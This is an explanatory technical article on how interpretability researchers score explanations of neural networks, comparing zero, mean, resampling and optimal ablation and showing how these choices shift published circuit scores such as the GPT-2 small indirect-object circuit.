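# Reference points for scoring explanations of neural networks: ablation baselines, trivial models and compute-equivalent loss

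## How an explanation of a network gets a score

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms people can follow, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A network computes in stages, and each stage combines the numbers it receives from the previous one (activations) with learned parameters (weights) to produce new activations. An explanation is a simpler account of all or part of this computation. Many explanations are precise enough to run, so researchers can test one by putting it in place of the part it describes and measuring how much worse the network's output becomes.

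Most of the networks in question are language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual measure of its quality is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text and measured in nats. Lower is better, and a model that always assigned the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

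*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the test. Researchers run the original model on a large dataset and record its loss, called the original loss. They then swap the explanation in for the part of the model it is meant to imitate, run the same data again, and record the new loss. This is called the spliced loss, because "splicing" is the common term for putting a substitute into a running network. The difference between the two losses measures how far the explanation falls short.

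### What researchers splice in

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. Later work often returns to the example in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification, to 26 attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. To run the circuit alone, they left those heads working and knocked out the others.

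Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests more detailed hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a simpler computation, with a map from its steps to parts of the network. Suppose the hypothesis is that one activation represents only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then the activations produced by the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable, because both start with a number greater than 3, and researchers can swap them. If the hypothesis treats a part of the network as unimportant, they replace its activation with one from a random other input. They work back from the output, making as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, and compare the "scrubbed" loss with the original.

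A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in a network from a large learned dictionary. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the approximation as

x ≈ x₀ + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M

where x is the activation vector, x₀ a fixed offset, each d a direction in the dictionary and each f the amount of that direction present. The dictionary holds far more directions than x has entries, but for any one input nearly all the amounts are zero. In the test, the rebuilt vector goes on to the next layer and the real one does not.

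A transcoder has nearly the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of a network layer and approximates that layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs on MLP sublayers, the blocks of a language model that process each token position separately. Splicing in a transcoder therefore replaces all of the layer's own computation with a sparse approximation.

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) wrote each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model, except the embeddings, as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder that they trained to be small. They also trained a second network to estimate which subcomponents the output depends on for each token. They test the decomposition by running the model with the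 unneeded subcomponents partly or fully switched off.

### The formula

Suppose the original loss is 2 nats and the spliced loss is 3. Losses of that size correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) for the right token of about 13.5% and about 5%. That is plainly a deterioration, but the single nat of difference gives no indication of whether the explanation has captured most of what the network does or hardly any of it. For that one needs a third number, the loss at which nothing counts as explained. This is the baseline loss, and the score places the spliced loss on the line between it and the original:

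score = (baseline loss − spliced loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

If the baseline loss is 13 nats, the explanation's loss is 3 and the network's is 2, the score is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91%. With a baseline of 5 nats, the same explanation of the same network would score (5 − 3) / (5 − 2), or about 67%, and with a baseline of 4 it would score 50%, although its loss is 1 nat above the network's in every case.

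Rajamanoharan and colleagues rearrange the formula as one minus the ratio of the two gaps and call the result "loss recovered". Their baseline is the loss with the activations at that point in the network set to zero, so an autoencoder that always output zeros would score 0% and a perfect one 100%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still defines recovered loss this way, with the same baseline. A substitute that does worse than the baseline scores below 0%, and one that lowers the network's original loss scores above 100%.

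The formula has no term for the size of the explanation, so a full copy of the network, spliced into the original, scores 100% and explains nothing. A similar problem arises in training: *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) points out that if good reconstruction were the only objective, the function that estimates which subcomponents matter could do perfectly by marking all of them as essential on every input. Its training objective therefore includes a penalty for marking subcomponents as important. Papers on sparse autoencoders and transcoders usually report the average number of active dictionary entries alongside the loss, because scores are only comparable at similar levels of sparsity.

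### The two places where ablation enters

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero, the component's average activation, its activation on another input, or the constant that gives the lowest loss. Ablation can be used at two separate steps in calculating a score, and much confusion about these scores comes from failing to distinguish them.

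An explanation nearly always leaves out part of the network's computation, and the spliced loss depends on the values the researcher puts in its place. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside their circuit with average activations, computed over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Causal scrubbing uses activations from other inputs. A sparse autoencoder leaves out the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct, and splicing in its reconstruction amounts to setting that error to zero.

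The choice of filler can change the result considerably. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a loss of 2.71. The spliced loss is 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on and only the remainder left out, and 3.02 with only those subcomponents whose estimated importance exceeds 0.5. One decomposition thus has several spliced losses even before a baseline is introduced. Circuit scores vary too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the circuit of Wang and colleagues scored lower when the filler was activations from other inputs than when it was averages. A circuit that passes with one filler may also fail with another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests its circuits by filling in averages, and acknowledges that they are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing.

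The second point is the baseline loss, which marks 0% on the scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure it without the autoencoder, by setting activations to zero to see how bad the loss becomes when the network is deliberately broken. Changing the ablation here changes the score without changing the spliced loss, as the move from 13 to 5 did above.

Some scores use ablation both as filler for the parts outside the explanation and as the baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) runs each circuit with everything outside it set to its mean, and takes as its baseline the model with everything set to its mean. A different choice of averages would therefore change both numbers. Wang and colleagues used ablation only as filler. They measured the average logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's, where a logit is the raw score a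 network gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The full network had a difference of 3.56 and the circuit fell short of that by 0.46, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the network's performance. The implied baseline is a logit difference of zero, meaning no preference between the two names, and it requires no ablation. Two papers that both report using "mean ablation" may therefore have used it in different steps of the calculation.

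### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The 87% figure measures what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) is that of the circuit run alone.

Wang and colleagues had found a reason not to rely on faithfulness alone. Three heads in their circuit, the "name movers", copy the correct name to the output. Knocking out all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing this job started doing it. A circuit without those backup heads can be perfectly faithful and still misdescribe the network. For comparison, the researchers built a naive circuit without the backups or the heads that push against the correct answer. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their proposed circuit.

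Their second criterion, completeness, is designed to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit, knock out K in the circuit and also in the full model, and compare. The circuit is complete if

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every K, where the backslash means "without". Their illustration is a model that contains two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to do the task. One of them alone is faithful. But take K to be that whole circuit: the explanation now has nothing left and fails, while the model carries on with the other copy, and the difference is large.

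The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences for their circuit, while the same subsets were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete. But their own circuit failed on subsets found by a greedy search, which built K head by head to make the difference as large as possible. The difference reached 3.09, which is also 87% of the original 3.56, though here a higher number is worse. The two circuits did about equally poorly under this search. Wang and colleagues thus reported that their circuit, the most studied in the field, did not pass the strict completeness test.

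Minimality tests for the opposite fault, a circuit that includes components that do nothing. For every component v, there should be some subset K of the rest of the circuit such that removing v after K changes F by a large amount. K is removed first because a component with a working duplicate looks useless until the duplicate is removed. Every component of the circuit passed, though for some the change was as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

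Later work has kept the word "completeness" but mostly dropped the search over subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler test, which removes the circuit from the network and measures how much of the behaviour is left, because sampling too few subsets makes the original test unreliable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* normalises the same quantity so that a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats completeness as another name for necessity and looks for an accuracy near zero once the circuit is removed.

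In the notation of Wang and colleagues, these tests check only the case where K is the entire circuit. They catch the two parallel copies but can miss a backup that depends on the circuit for its input. For example, head A might feed both head B and a spare head B′, while the proposed circuit contains only A and B. Removing both A and B leaves B′ with nothing to read, so the behaviour disappears and the circuit passes the test. Removing only B leaves the full network working through B′, but the circuit fails. A partial removal like this revealed the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

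Outside circuit research, "completeness" often refers much more loosely to how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for. The score formula measures completeness only in this loose sense, so an explanation that scores 91% may still fail the strict test. The naive circuit, for example, reproduced the network's behaviour almost exactly but failed the strict test at the first attempt.

"Faithful" likewise has more than one meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition parameter-faithful if its components add up to the original weights, and mechanistically faithful if every set of components that includes the important ones is enough to reproduce the output. The second requirement resembles strict completeness. If two components push the output in opposite directions, removing both may do no harm, but removing only one does, so both count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues note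 that a low spliced loss is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

### Better than what?

Any score built on the formula compares the explanation with a baseline. If the baseline is an ablated network, a high score means that the explanation does better than a broken network, which may be a very low bar. Guessing uniformly over the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary of Bushnaq and colleagues' model would give a loss of about 10.8 nats, so a broken network with a loss of 13 does worse than uniform guessing. If the baseline is a trivial predictor, such as one that looks only at the current token, a high score means that the explanation has captured something beyond simple word statistics. A third approach drops the baseline loss and looks for a model that is smaller or had less training but has the same loss as the spliced network.

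The same explanation can score very differently depending on the reference point. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports on an autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries, trained on GPT-4's activations. The autoencoder scores 98.2% against a baseline of zeroed activations. But when it is spliced into GPT-4, the model's loss is what one would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

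## What zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation do to a network

The four common ablations all overwrite a component's activation and differ in the value they write. Let A(x) be the activation of a component A on input x, and let M(x, a) be the network's output on x when a researcher sets that activation to a and lets everything after it recompute. The untouched network outputs M(x, A(x)). In its place,

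- zero ablation gives M(x, 0);
- mean ablation gives M(x, μ), where μ is the average of A over a reference set of inputs;
- resampling ablation gives M(x, A(x′)), where x′ is another input, drawn at random and independently of x;
- optimal ablation gives M(x, a*), where a* is the constant that makes the average loss as small as possible.

The replacement value does not depend on x in any of the four methods. Li and Janson (2024) define total ablation by this property in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Other methods remove only part of the information. Counterfactual ablation, for instance, takes the activation from a copy of the prompt with only the names changed, so the replacement still reflects much of x. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use reference prompts of this kind in *AtP* to measure a component's contribution. Their definition excludes zeros and averages because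 real inputs may never produce those values.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's activation into μ + δ(x), an average plus a deviation that depends on the input x. It points out that zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling replaces the activation with μ + δ(x′), its value on a different input x′. This preserves the average and spread of the head's activations but breaks their relation to the rest of the network, which is still processing x.

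| Ablation | Average value | Variation between inputs | Correlation with components left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | lost | lost | lost |
| Mean | kept | lost | lost |
| Resampling | kept | kept, but from other inputs | lost |
| Optimal | replaced by the least costly constant | lost | lost |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. *Thinking Sparks!* chose it as a deliberately aggressive test, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely. The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school maths problems. Performance dropped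 by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so the heads' average output apparently contributed little to performance.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has to output a + b, where a and b are independent numbers that vary from input to input. The mean of a is 3, the mean of b is 0, and both have variance 1. One component carries a, another carries b, and the network adds them exactly, so its squared-error loss is 0. The explanation being tested keeps the component that carries a and drops the other.

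Replacing a quantity z with a constant c gives an average squared error of

E[(z − c)²] = Var(z) + (E[z] − c)²

Replacing it with an independent draw z′ from the same distribution gives

E[(z − z′)²] = Var(z) + Var(z′) = 2 Var(z)

Because the original loss is 0, the score formula reduces to 1 − (spliced loss / baseline loss).

With zero ablation throughout, the explanation outputs a and misses b, so its spliced loss is Var(b) = 1. The baseline outputs 0 on every input. Its error is a + b, which has variance 2 and mean 3, so its loss is 2 + 3² = 11. The score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

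Mean ablation replaces b with its average, 0, and the spliced loss is again 1. The baseline now outputs 3 on every input and has a loss of 2, the variance of a + b. The score is 1 − 1/2, or 50%.

With resampling, the explanation outputs a + b′, where b′ comes from another input, and its loss is 2 Var(b) = 2. The baseline outputs a′ + b′ and has a loss of 2 × 2 = 4. The score is 1 − 2/4, again 50%.

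A researcher might also resample b but use the mean-ablated network as the baseline. The spliced loss and the baseline loss are then both 2, so the score is 1 − 2/2 = 0%.

| Replacement for b | Baseline | Spliced loss | Baseline loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 1 | 11 | 91% |
| Mean | Mean | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Resampled | Resampled | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Resampled | Mean | 2 | 2 | 0% |

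Nine of the eleven units in the zero-ablated baseline come from the average of a, which is the same on every input. A constant output of 3 would therefore score 1 − 2/11, or 82%. An explanation that kept b and dropped a would score only 1 − 10/11, or 9%, although a and b account for equal shares of the variation.

The 0% is misleading in the opposite direction, because the explanation does follow half of the variation in the target. The random b′ adds as much error as the error removed by tracking a, so the total error is no better than that of always outputting 3. Resampling and mean ablation agree at 50% only because, under squared error, resampling doubles both the spliced loss and the baseline loss relative to mean ablation. This doubling doesn't generally hold for cross-entropy, so the two scores need not agree there.

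Optimal ablation would give the same 50% as mean ablation here. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared error and the rest of the network is linear in the ablated activation, but language models meet neither condition.

### Choosing the replacement inputs

The averages in the example came from the test inputs. If the researcher had taken them from a reference set in which a averaged 1 instead of 3, the baseline would output 1, its loss would be 2 + (3 − 1)² = 6, and the score would rise from 50% to 83%.

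For a language task, the reference set might be the task's own prompts, altered versions of them, or ordinary text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over altered prompts when it repeats its experiments with mean ablation. Li and Janson compared the task's own prompts with altered ones on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and found almost no difference. Ablating a single component raised the loss by an average of 0.0405 with the task's own prompts and 0.0412 with altered ones. Ordinary text differs more from the task's prompts. An average over sentences from one task preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as a name coming next. A component that only signals this would seem unimportant under the task's average and important under an average over general text.

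Position in the prompt also matters, so Li and Janson computed a separate average for each token position over 20,000 prompts. Because the prompts differed in length, the average at the last position of the longest prompt would have been that prompt's own activation, which contains the information that ablation should remove. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They left the first position alone because it holds a padding token that is the same in every input, and attention heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant.

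With resampling, the researcher must also decide whether ablated components should share a replacement input. Redwood Research considers a hypothesis that treats four activations as unimportant, two feeding one important step and two feeding another. All four could take their values from one input, the two feeding each step could share an input, or each activation could have its own. Redwood Research regards these as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. More independent draws test a more specific claim, because the claim then permits more swaps. By default, Redwood Research draws one replacement input per important step. It does not draw one for every activation because a network can always be rewritten as an equivalent one with different nodes, which would then call for different draws, and because the inputs to each step should keep some of the correlations they have in training.

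If a and b instead have a correlation of 0.5, a + b has variance 3. The explanation that keeps a and resamples b still has a loss of 2. If the baseline takes a′ and b′ from the same input, its loss is 3 + 3 = 6 and the explanation's score is 67%. If it takes them from different inputs, a′ + b′ has variance 2, so the baseline loss is 3 + 2 = 5 and the score is 60%.

### Redwood Research's case for resampling

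Redwood Research gives three reasons for avoiding zeros and averages.

Zero and mean ablation can push activations off the training distribution. The mean of a set of activations may be far from any value the component actually produces. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often and the next step squares it. The result is always 1, so the network doesn't use the sign. Zero and mean ablation both insert 0, which changes the result to 0 and makes the component look essential. Resampling inserts +1 or −1, so the result stays at 1, and the test correctly shows that swapping one activation for another does no harm.

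The effect on performance is also hard to predict. Redwood Research imagines a regression model that happens to give larger answers when one module is set to its average value. The module never took that value during training, so nothing constrained the model's behaviour there. On data for which the module is irrelevant, mean ablation makes the model worse if it tends to guess too high, so the module seems useful, and improves it if it tends to guess too low, so the module seems harmful.

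Finally, zero and mean ablation remove variation that the network relies on. Suppose a network has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and was trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero during training. The network normally computes its output from M1 and M2, but when dropout zeroes M2, it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. If M2's activation averages zero, zero and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over, the loss barely changes, and M2 seems to do nothing. If the researcher instead resamples M2, nothing triggers the switch to M3. The network then uses M2's value from a different input, and its loss rises.

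Redwood Research calls the example somewhat unrealistic, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small behave much like M3. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for such backups that measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact network and once with a set of primary components already ablated. In the dropout example, M3 would have almost no effect in the intact network and a large one with M2 removed. The search takes little compute, with two runs over the data per candidate plus two shared ones.

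In the dropout example, the right ablation depends on the question. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes causal scrubbing as a way to find out how good the model would be if it relied on no correlations in the input except those named in the explanation. The intact network relies on M2, so an explanation that omits M2 is wrong, however well the network could perform without it. Someone deciding which modules to delete would want to know that M2 can be left out, and zero ablation would show that.

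### Misleading replacements

The main objection to resampling is that it inserts false information as well as removing true information. Li and Janson call the first effect spoofing and the second deletion. Deletion removes information about the current input that the network needed. Spoofing happens when the replacement causes later computation to treat the input as a different one, or when it conflicts with what the intact components carry and produces a combination that never occurred in training.

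Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, x and x′, and two labels. It gives x the first label and x′ the second, each with probability 1, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. But if a researcher runs x with the component's activation from x′, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite. If the two inputs are equally common, resampling picks the wrong one half the time, so the average loss is also infinite.

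Resampling causes milder spoofing in the a + b example. Losing b raises the squared error by 1 unit, and resampling it raises the error by 2, because b′ introduces its own error. Zero ablation can spoof as well. Of the 11 units of squared error in the zero-ablated baseline, 9 arise because the network receives a = 0, an unusual value that pulls its answer far below the average.

Spoofing also changes the lowest score on the scale. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) evaluates explanations of language models by overwriting everything outside the explanation. When the replacements came from a contrasting input, the fully overwritten model had an accuracy of 0, because those activations together produce the other answer. With zeros, its accuracy was about 0.5, which is chance. To make the results comparable, the paper rescaled one of its measures from *x* to 2*x* − 1.

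Li and Janson also raise a strong objection to the claim that resampling keeps the network on its training distribution. One can usually recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of activations that training never produced, even if the replacement is itself a real activation. Redwood Research's default of drawing several activations from one input partly fixes this by preserving the correlations among the ablated parts, though not those between the ablated parts and the rest of the network.

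The mismatch is worst when the replacement sentence has a different structure. A prompt in the indirect object dataset might read "Friends Alice and Bob found a bone at the store", and its random replacement might begin "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument". Hardly any words in the two sentences correspond by position, and Li and Janson found that resampling produced a relatively high loss on this task. The loss was relatively low on Greater-Than, where the model completes a date range with a later year and every prompt follows one template. Counterfactual ablation avoids the mismatch by keeping the words aligned, but it requires a suitable partner for every sentence. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every word after "is" by one position.

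Some findings appear only under resampling. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation (p between 0.094 and 0.211), and it vanished under zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and that the circuits were not really specialised. The zero-ablation result adds little support, because zero ablation left the larger models with accuracies of at most 0.02, too low for any advantage to be visible.

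Li and Janson reach the opposite conclusion from Redwood Research about dropout. A network trained with dropout learns to treat a zero as missing information, so zero ablation measures deletion accurately and spoofing disappears. They still do not recommend using dropout to make networks more interpretable, because it encourages many components to duplicate each other's work, which makes it harder to tell what each one does.

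### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from a question: what is the best performance the network could have achieved on a task without this component? They require the ablated network to differ from the original only in the component's value, and that value to carry no information about the current input. Among the replacements that meet both conditions they choose the one with the lowest loss:

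a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is a random input from the task, M(X) is the full network's output, and L measures how far the ablated network's output is from M(X). For language models, L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

By definition, no constant, including zero and the mean, gives a lower average loss than a*. Resampling can't give a lower loss either. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always has the value a. A resampled activation varies between runs but is independent of the current input, so its expected loss is an average of g over the resampled values, which cannot be lower than the minimum, g(a*). If zero, mean or resampling ablation gives a higher loss than a*, the excess cannot come from missing information, because a* conveys no more about the input than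 they do. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing.

In the squaring example, the best constant differs from the mean. The component outputs +1 or −1 with a mean of 0, and mean ablation gives a squared error of 1. Setting a* to either +1 or −1 gives a loss of 0.

In a real network there is no exact formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning networks, derives a formula for a single unit by approximating the change in loss with a quadratic. If A_s is the unit's activation on sample s, and g_s and h_s are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to that activation, then

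c* = (Σ h_s A_s) / (Σ h_s) − (Σ g_s) / (Σ h_s)

provided the total curvature is positive. The first term is an average that gives more weight to samples on which the loss is sensitive to the unit. The second shifts the constant in whichever direction lowers the loss overall. If the curvature is the same on every sample and the slopes cancel out, as they do in the a + b example, the formula reduces to the ordinary mean.

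The name "optimal ablation" is used for more than one objective. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also starts from the mean and uses gradient descent, but it minimises the cross-entropy loss on the task's dataset instead of the distance from the original network's output. The ablated network can then do better than the original if the component was hurting performance on that task, whereas under the distance measure it can at best match the original. Li and Janson prefer the distance because a component that hurts performance is still part of how the network behaves.

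### Li and Janson's measurements

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time, on the indirect object task. For each method, the table shows the average increase in loss, the ratio of optimal-ablation loss to that method's loss for the median component, and how closely the method's ranking of components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

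| Ablation | Average loss increase | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean, altered prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean, task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about two-thirds of the loss under mean ablation and more than four-fifths of the loss under resampling was avoidable without giving the network any information about the input. The correlations are weaker evidence because they are measured against counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson argue suffers from some spoofing. The average loss under counterfactual ablation is more than eight times that under optimal ablation, but the two are nearly equal for the median component,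 so a few components must account for most of the gap.

The differences were also large for circuits. Li and Janson represented GPT-2 small as a graph of 32,491 connections and searched for the best circuit of each size under each ablation. For circuits with 1,000 connections, the loss on the indirect object task under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

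Li and Janson then tested the circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the handmade one on the indirect object task and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, automated search found circuits with fewer connections than the handmade ones and losses 84–85% lower on the indirect object task and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson take the smaller gaps as evidence for optimal ablation, because researchers chose the handmade circuits after careful study and these should be close to the best available. That inference holds only if the handmade circuits are nearly right. If they are missing important parts, the larger gaps could be more accurate.

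A third experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The researchers blanked out the subject, restored the original activations of a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability of "Paris" came back. When the subject was blanked with random noise, as in earlier work, restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. With an optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise. Optimal ablation thus gave a sharper picture of where the information passes, though this doesn't show that the picture is correct.

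Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. If a component always sends a strong and exact signal, there may be no neutral constant to replace it with, so some spoofing remains. The constant also reflects whatever the task's inputs have in common. If every prompt has the answer "Paris", for example, a constant in the last layer could supply that answer without the circuit.

Redwood Research's dropout example is also a problem for optimal ablation. The best constant for M2 would be zero, which brings in M3, so M2 would look almost irrelevant. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may draw out mechanisms that the network does not normally use for a task, but they doubt that there are many of these on complex tasks, because the redundancy would waste capacity. However, Wang and colleagues found such mechanisms, the backup heads in GPT-2 small, on the task that Li and Janson used for their main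 comparison.

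## How the choice of ablation changes the scores of published circuits

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their indirect-object circuit on one test. Other reasonable tests of the same 26 heads give quite different scores, some above 100%.

### The test behind the 87%

Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and an average probability of 49%. The researchers proposed that the network finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. The circuit includes each of its heads only at particular token positions, and these head-position pairs make up 1.1% of all those in the network. Running the circuit alone therefore means overwriting almost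 99% of what the attention heads produce.

Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, called "ABC" prompts, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They rejected zeros because the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a fixed offset. They also didn't average over the test sentences. One name appears twice in every test sentence, so that average would still carry the information that a name is duplicated, which the circuit has to compute. They averaged each template separately because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

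This filler still encodes the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

### Other tests of the same circuit

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders describe a circuit test as a set of six choices. The researcher decides how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. The researcher also decides whether to start from a normal prompt and destroy information or start from an altered prompt and restore it, and whether to do this inside or outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

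Some of these options look equivalent but let information flow through different parts of the network. If a researcher runs the normal prompt and overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt, information about the normal prompt can flow only through the circuit. If the researcher instead runs the altered prompt and restores the normal activations inside the circuit, that information can also spread through connections that the circuit leaves out.

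Researchers can ablate either the components of GPT-2 (nodes) or the connections between them (edges). Each component reads the sum of what earlier components have written, so one can treat each earlier component's contribution to that sum as a separate connection. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives, while ablating an edge changes only what the component at the end of that edge receives. Wang and colleagues claimed specific connections between their heads but scored the circuit by ablating nodes, so their test allowed the 26 heads to pass information to each other along connections that the circuit does not include.

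Miller and colleagues changed one feature of the test at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of averaging over them | Lower (p = 0.00001 for nodes, not significant for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position instead of the ones the circuit specifies | Consistently lower |
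| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher with each increase |
| Test on sentences that name the subject first | Higher than on sentences that name the recipient first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Edge ablation at the specified token positions is the test that best matches the original claim, and it gave a median score well over 100%. This is surprising because the edge test should remove everything that the node test removes, plus the unlisted connections between circuit heads. Those extra connections were probably lowering the logit difference on balance.

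The p-value for nodes makes it very unlikely that the effect of resampling is due to chance. For edges, the test only failed to detect a difference, and on another circuit the difference was clear. Heimersheim and Janiak described the circuit that a small four-layer model uses to complete parameter names in Python documentation. They listed specific edges and token positions but tested the circuit only by resampling nodes, at all positions. When Miller and colleagues tested its edges, the circuit scored much better with average activations than with resampled ones. It also scored poorly when they restricted it to the stated token positions, which suggests that much of its computation happens at other positions.

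The effects of resampling and of the number of ABC prompts probably have the same cause. In the squared-error example of the previous section, replacing a quantity z with the average of n independent draws gives an expected error of

Var(z) × (1 + 1/n)

Resampling is the same as averaging over one prompt (n = 1), and averaging over a very large set brings the error close to its minimum, Var(z). Wang and colleagues used about seven ABC prompts per template, which would leave the error about 14% above that minimum. The formula does not carry over exactly to logit differences, but it predicts Miller and colleagues' finding that the score rises with the number of prompts and is lowest for resampling. Two papers that both use "mean ablation over ABC prompts" may therefore report different scores only because one averaged over more prompts.

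In a third case, the choice of ablation changed the score of the fully ablated network. Nanda and colleagues studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With every component set to its average, the model picked the right sport about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When the ablation instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete who played a different sport, both the fully ablated model and the circuit were right 0% of the time. Miller and colleagues do not take this as evidence against the original finding, because Nanda and colleagues were trying to locate where the model recalls facts, not to describe a complete circuit.

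### Scores above 100%

A circuit's logit difference can exceed the full network's. The full network averages 3.56 on the indirect-object task, so a circuit that averaged 4.27 would score 120%. This can easily happen because some parts of the network reduce the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, and kept both in the circuit. They suggested that these heads make the network's predictions less confident, which avoids a high loss when it is wrong. A circuit without them would favour the correct name more strongly and score higher, but it would describe the network less well.

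A score of 120% is therefore as far from the network's behaviour as a score of 80%. This matters if the goal is to learn how the network behaves, though it may not if the goal is to learn which parts help with the task. Scoring with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output and the network's avoids the problem, because the divergence can't fall below zero and so the score can't exceed 100%.

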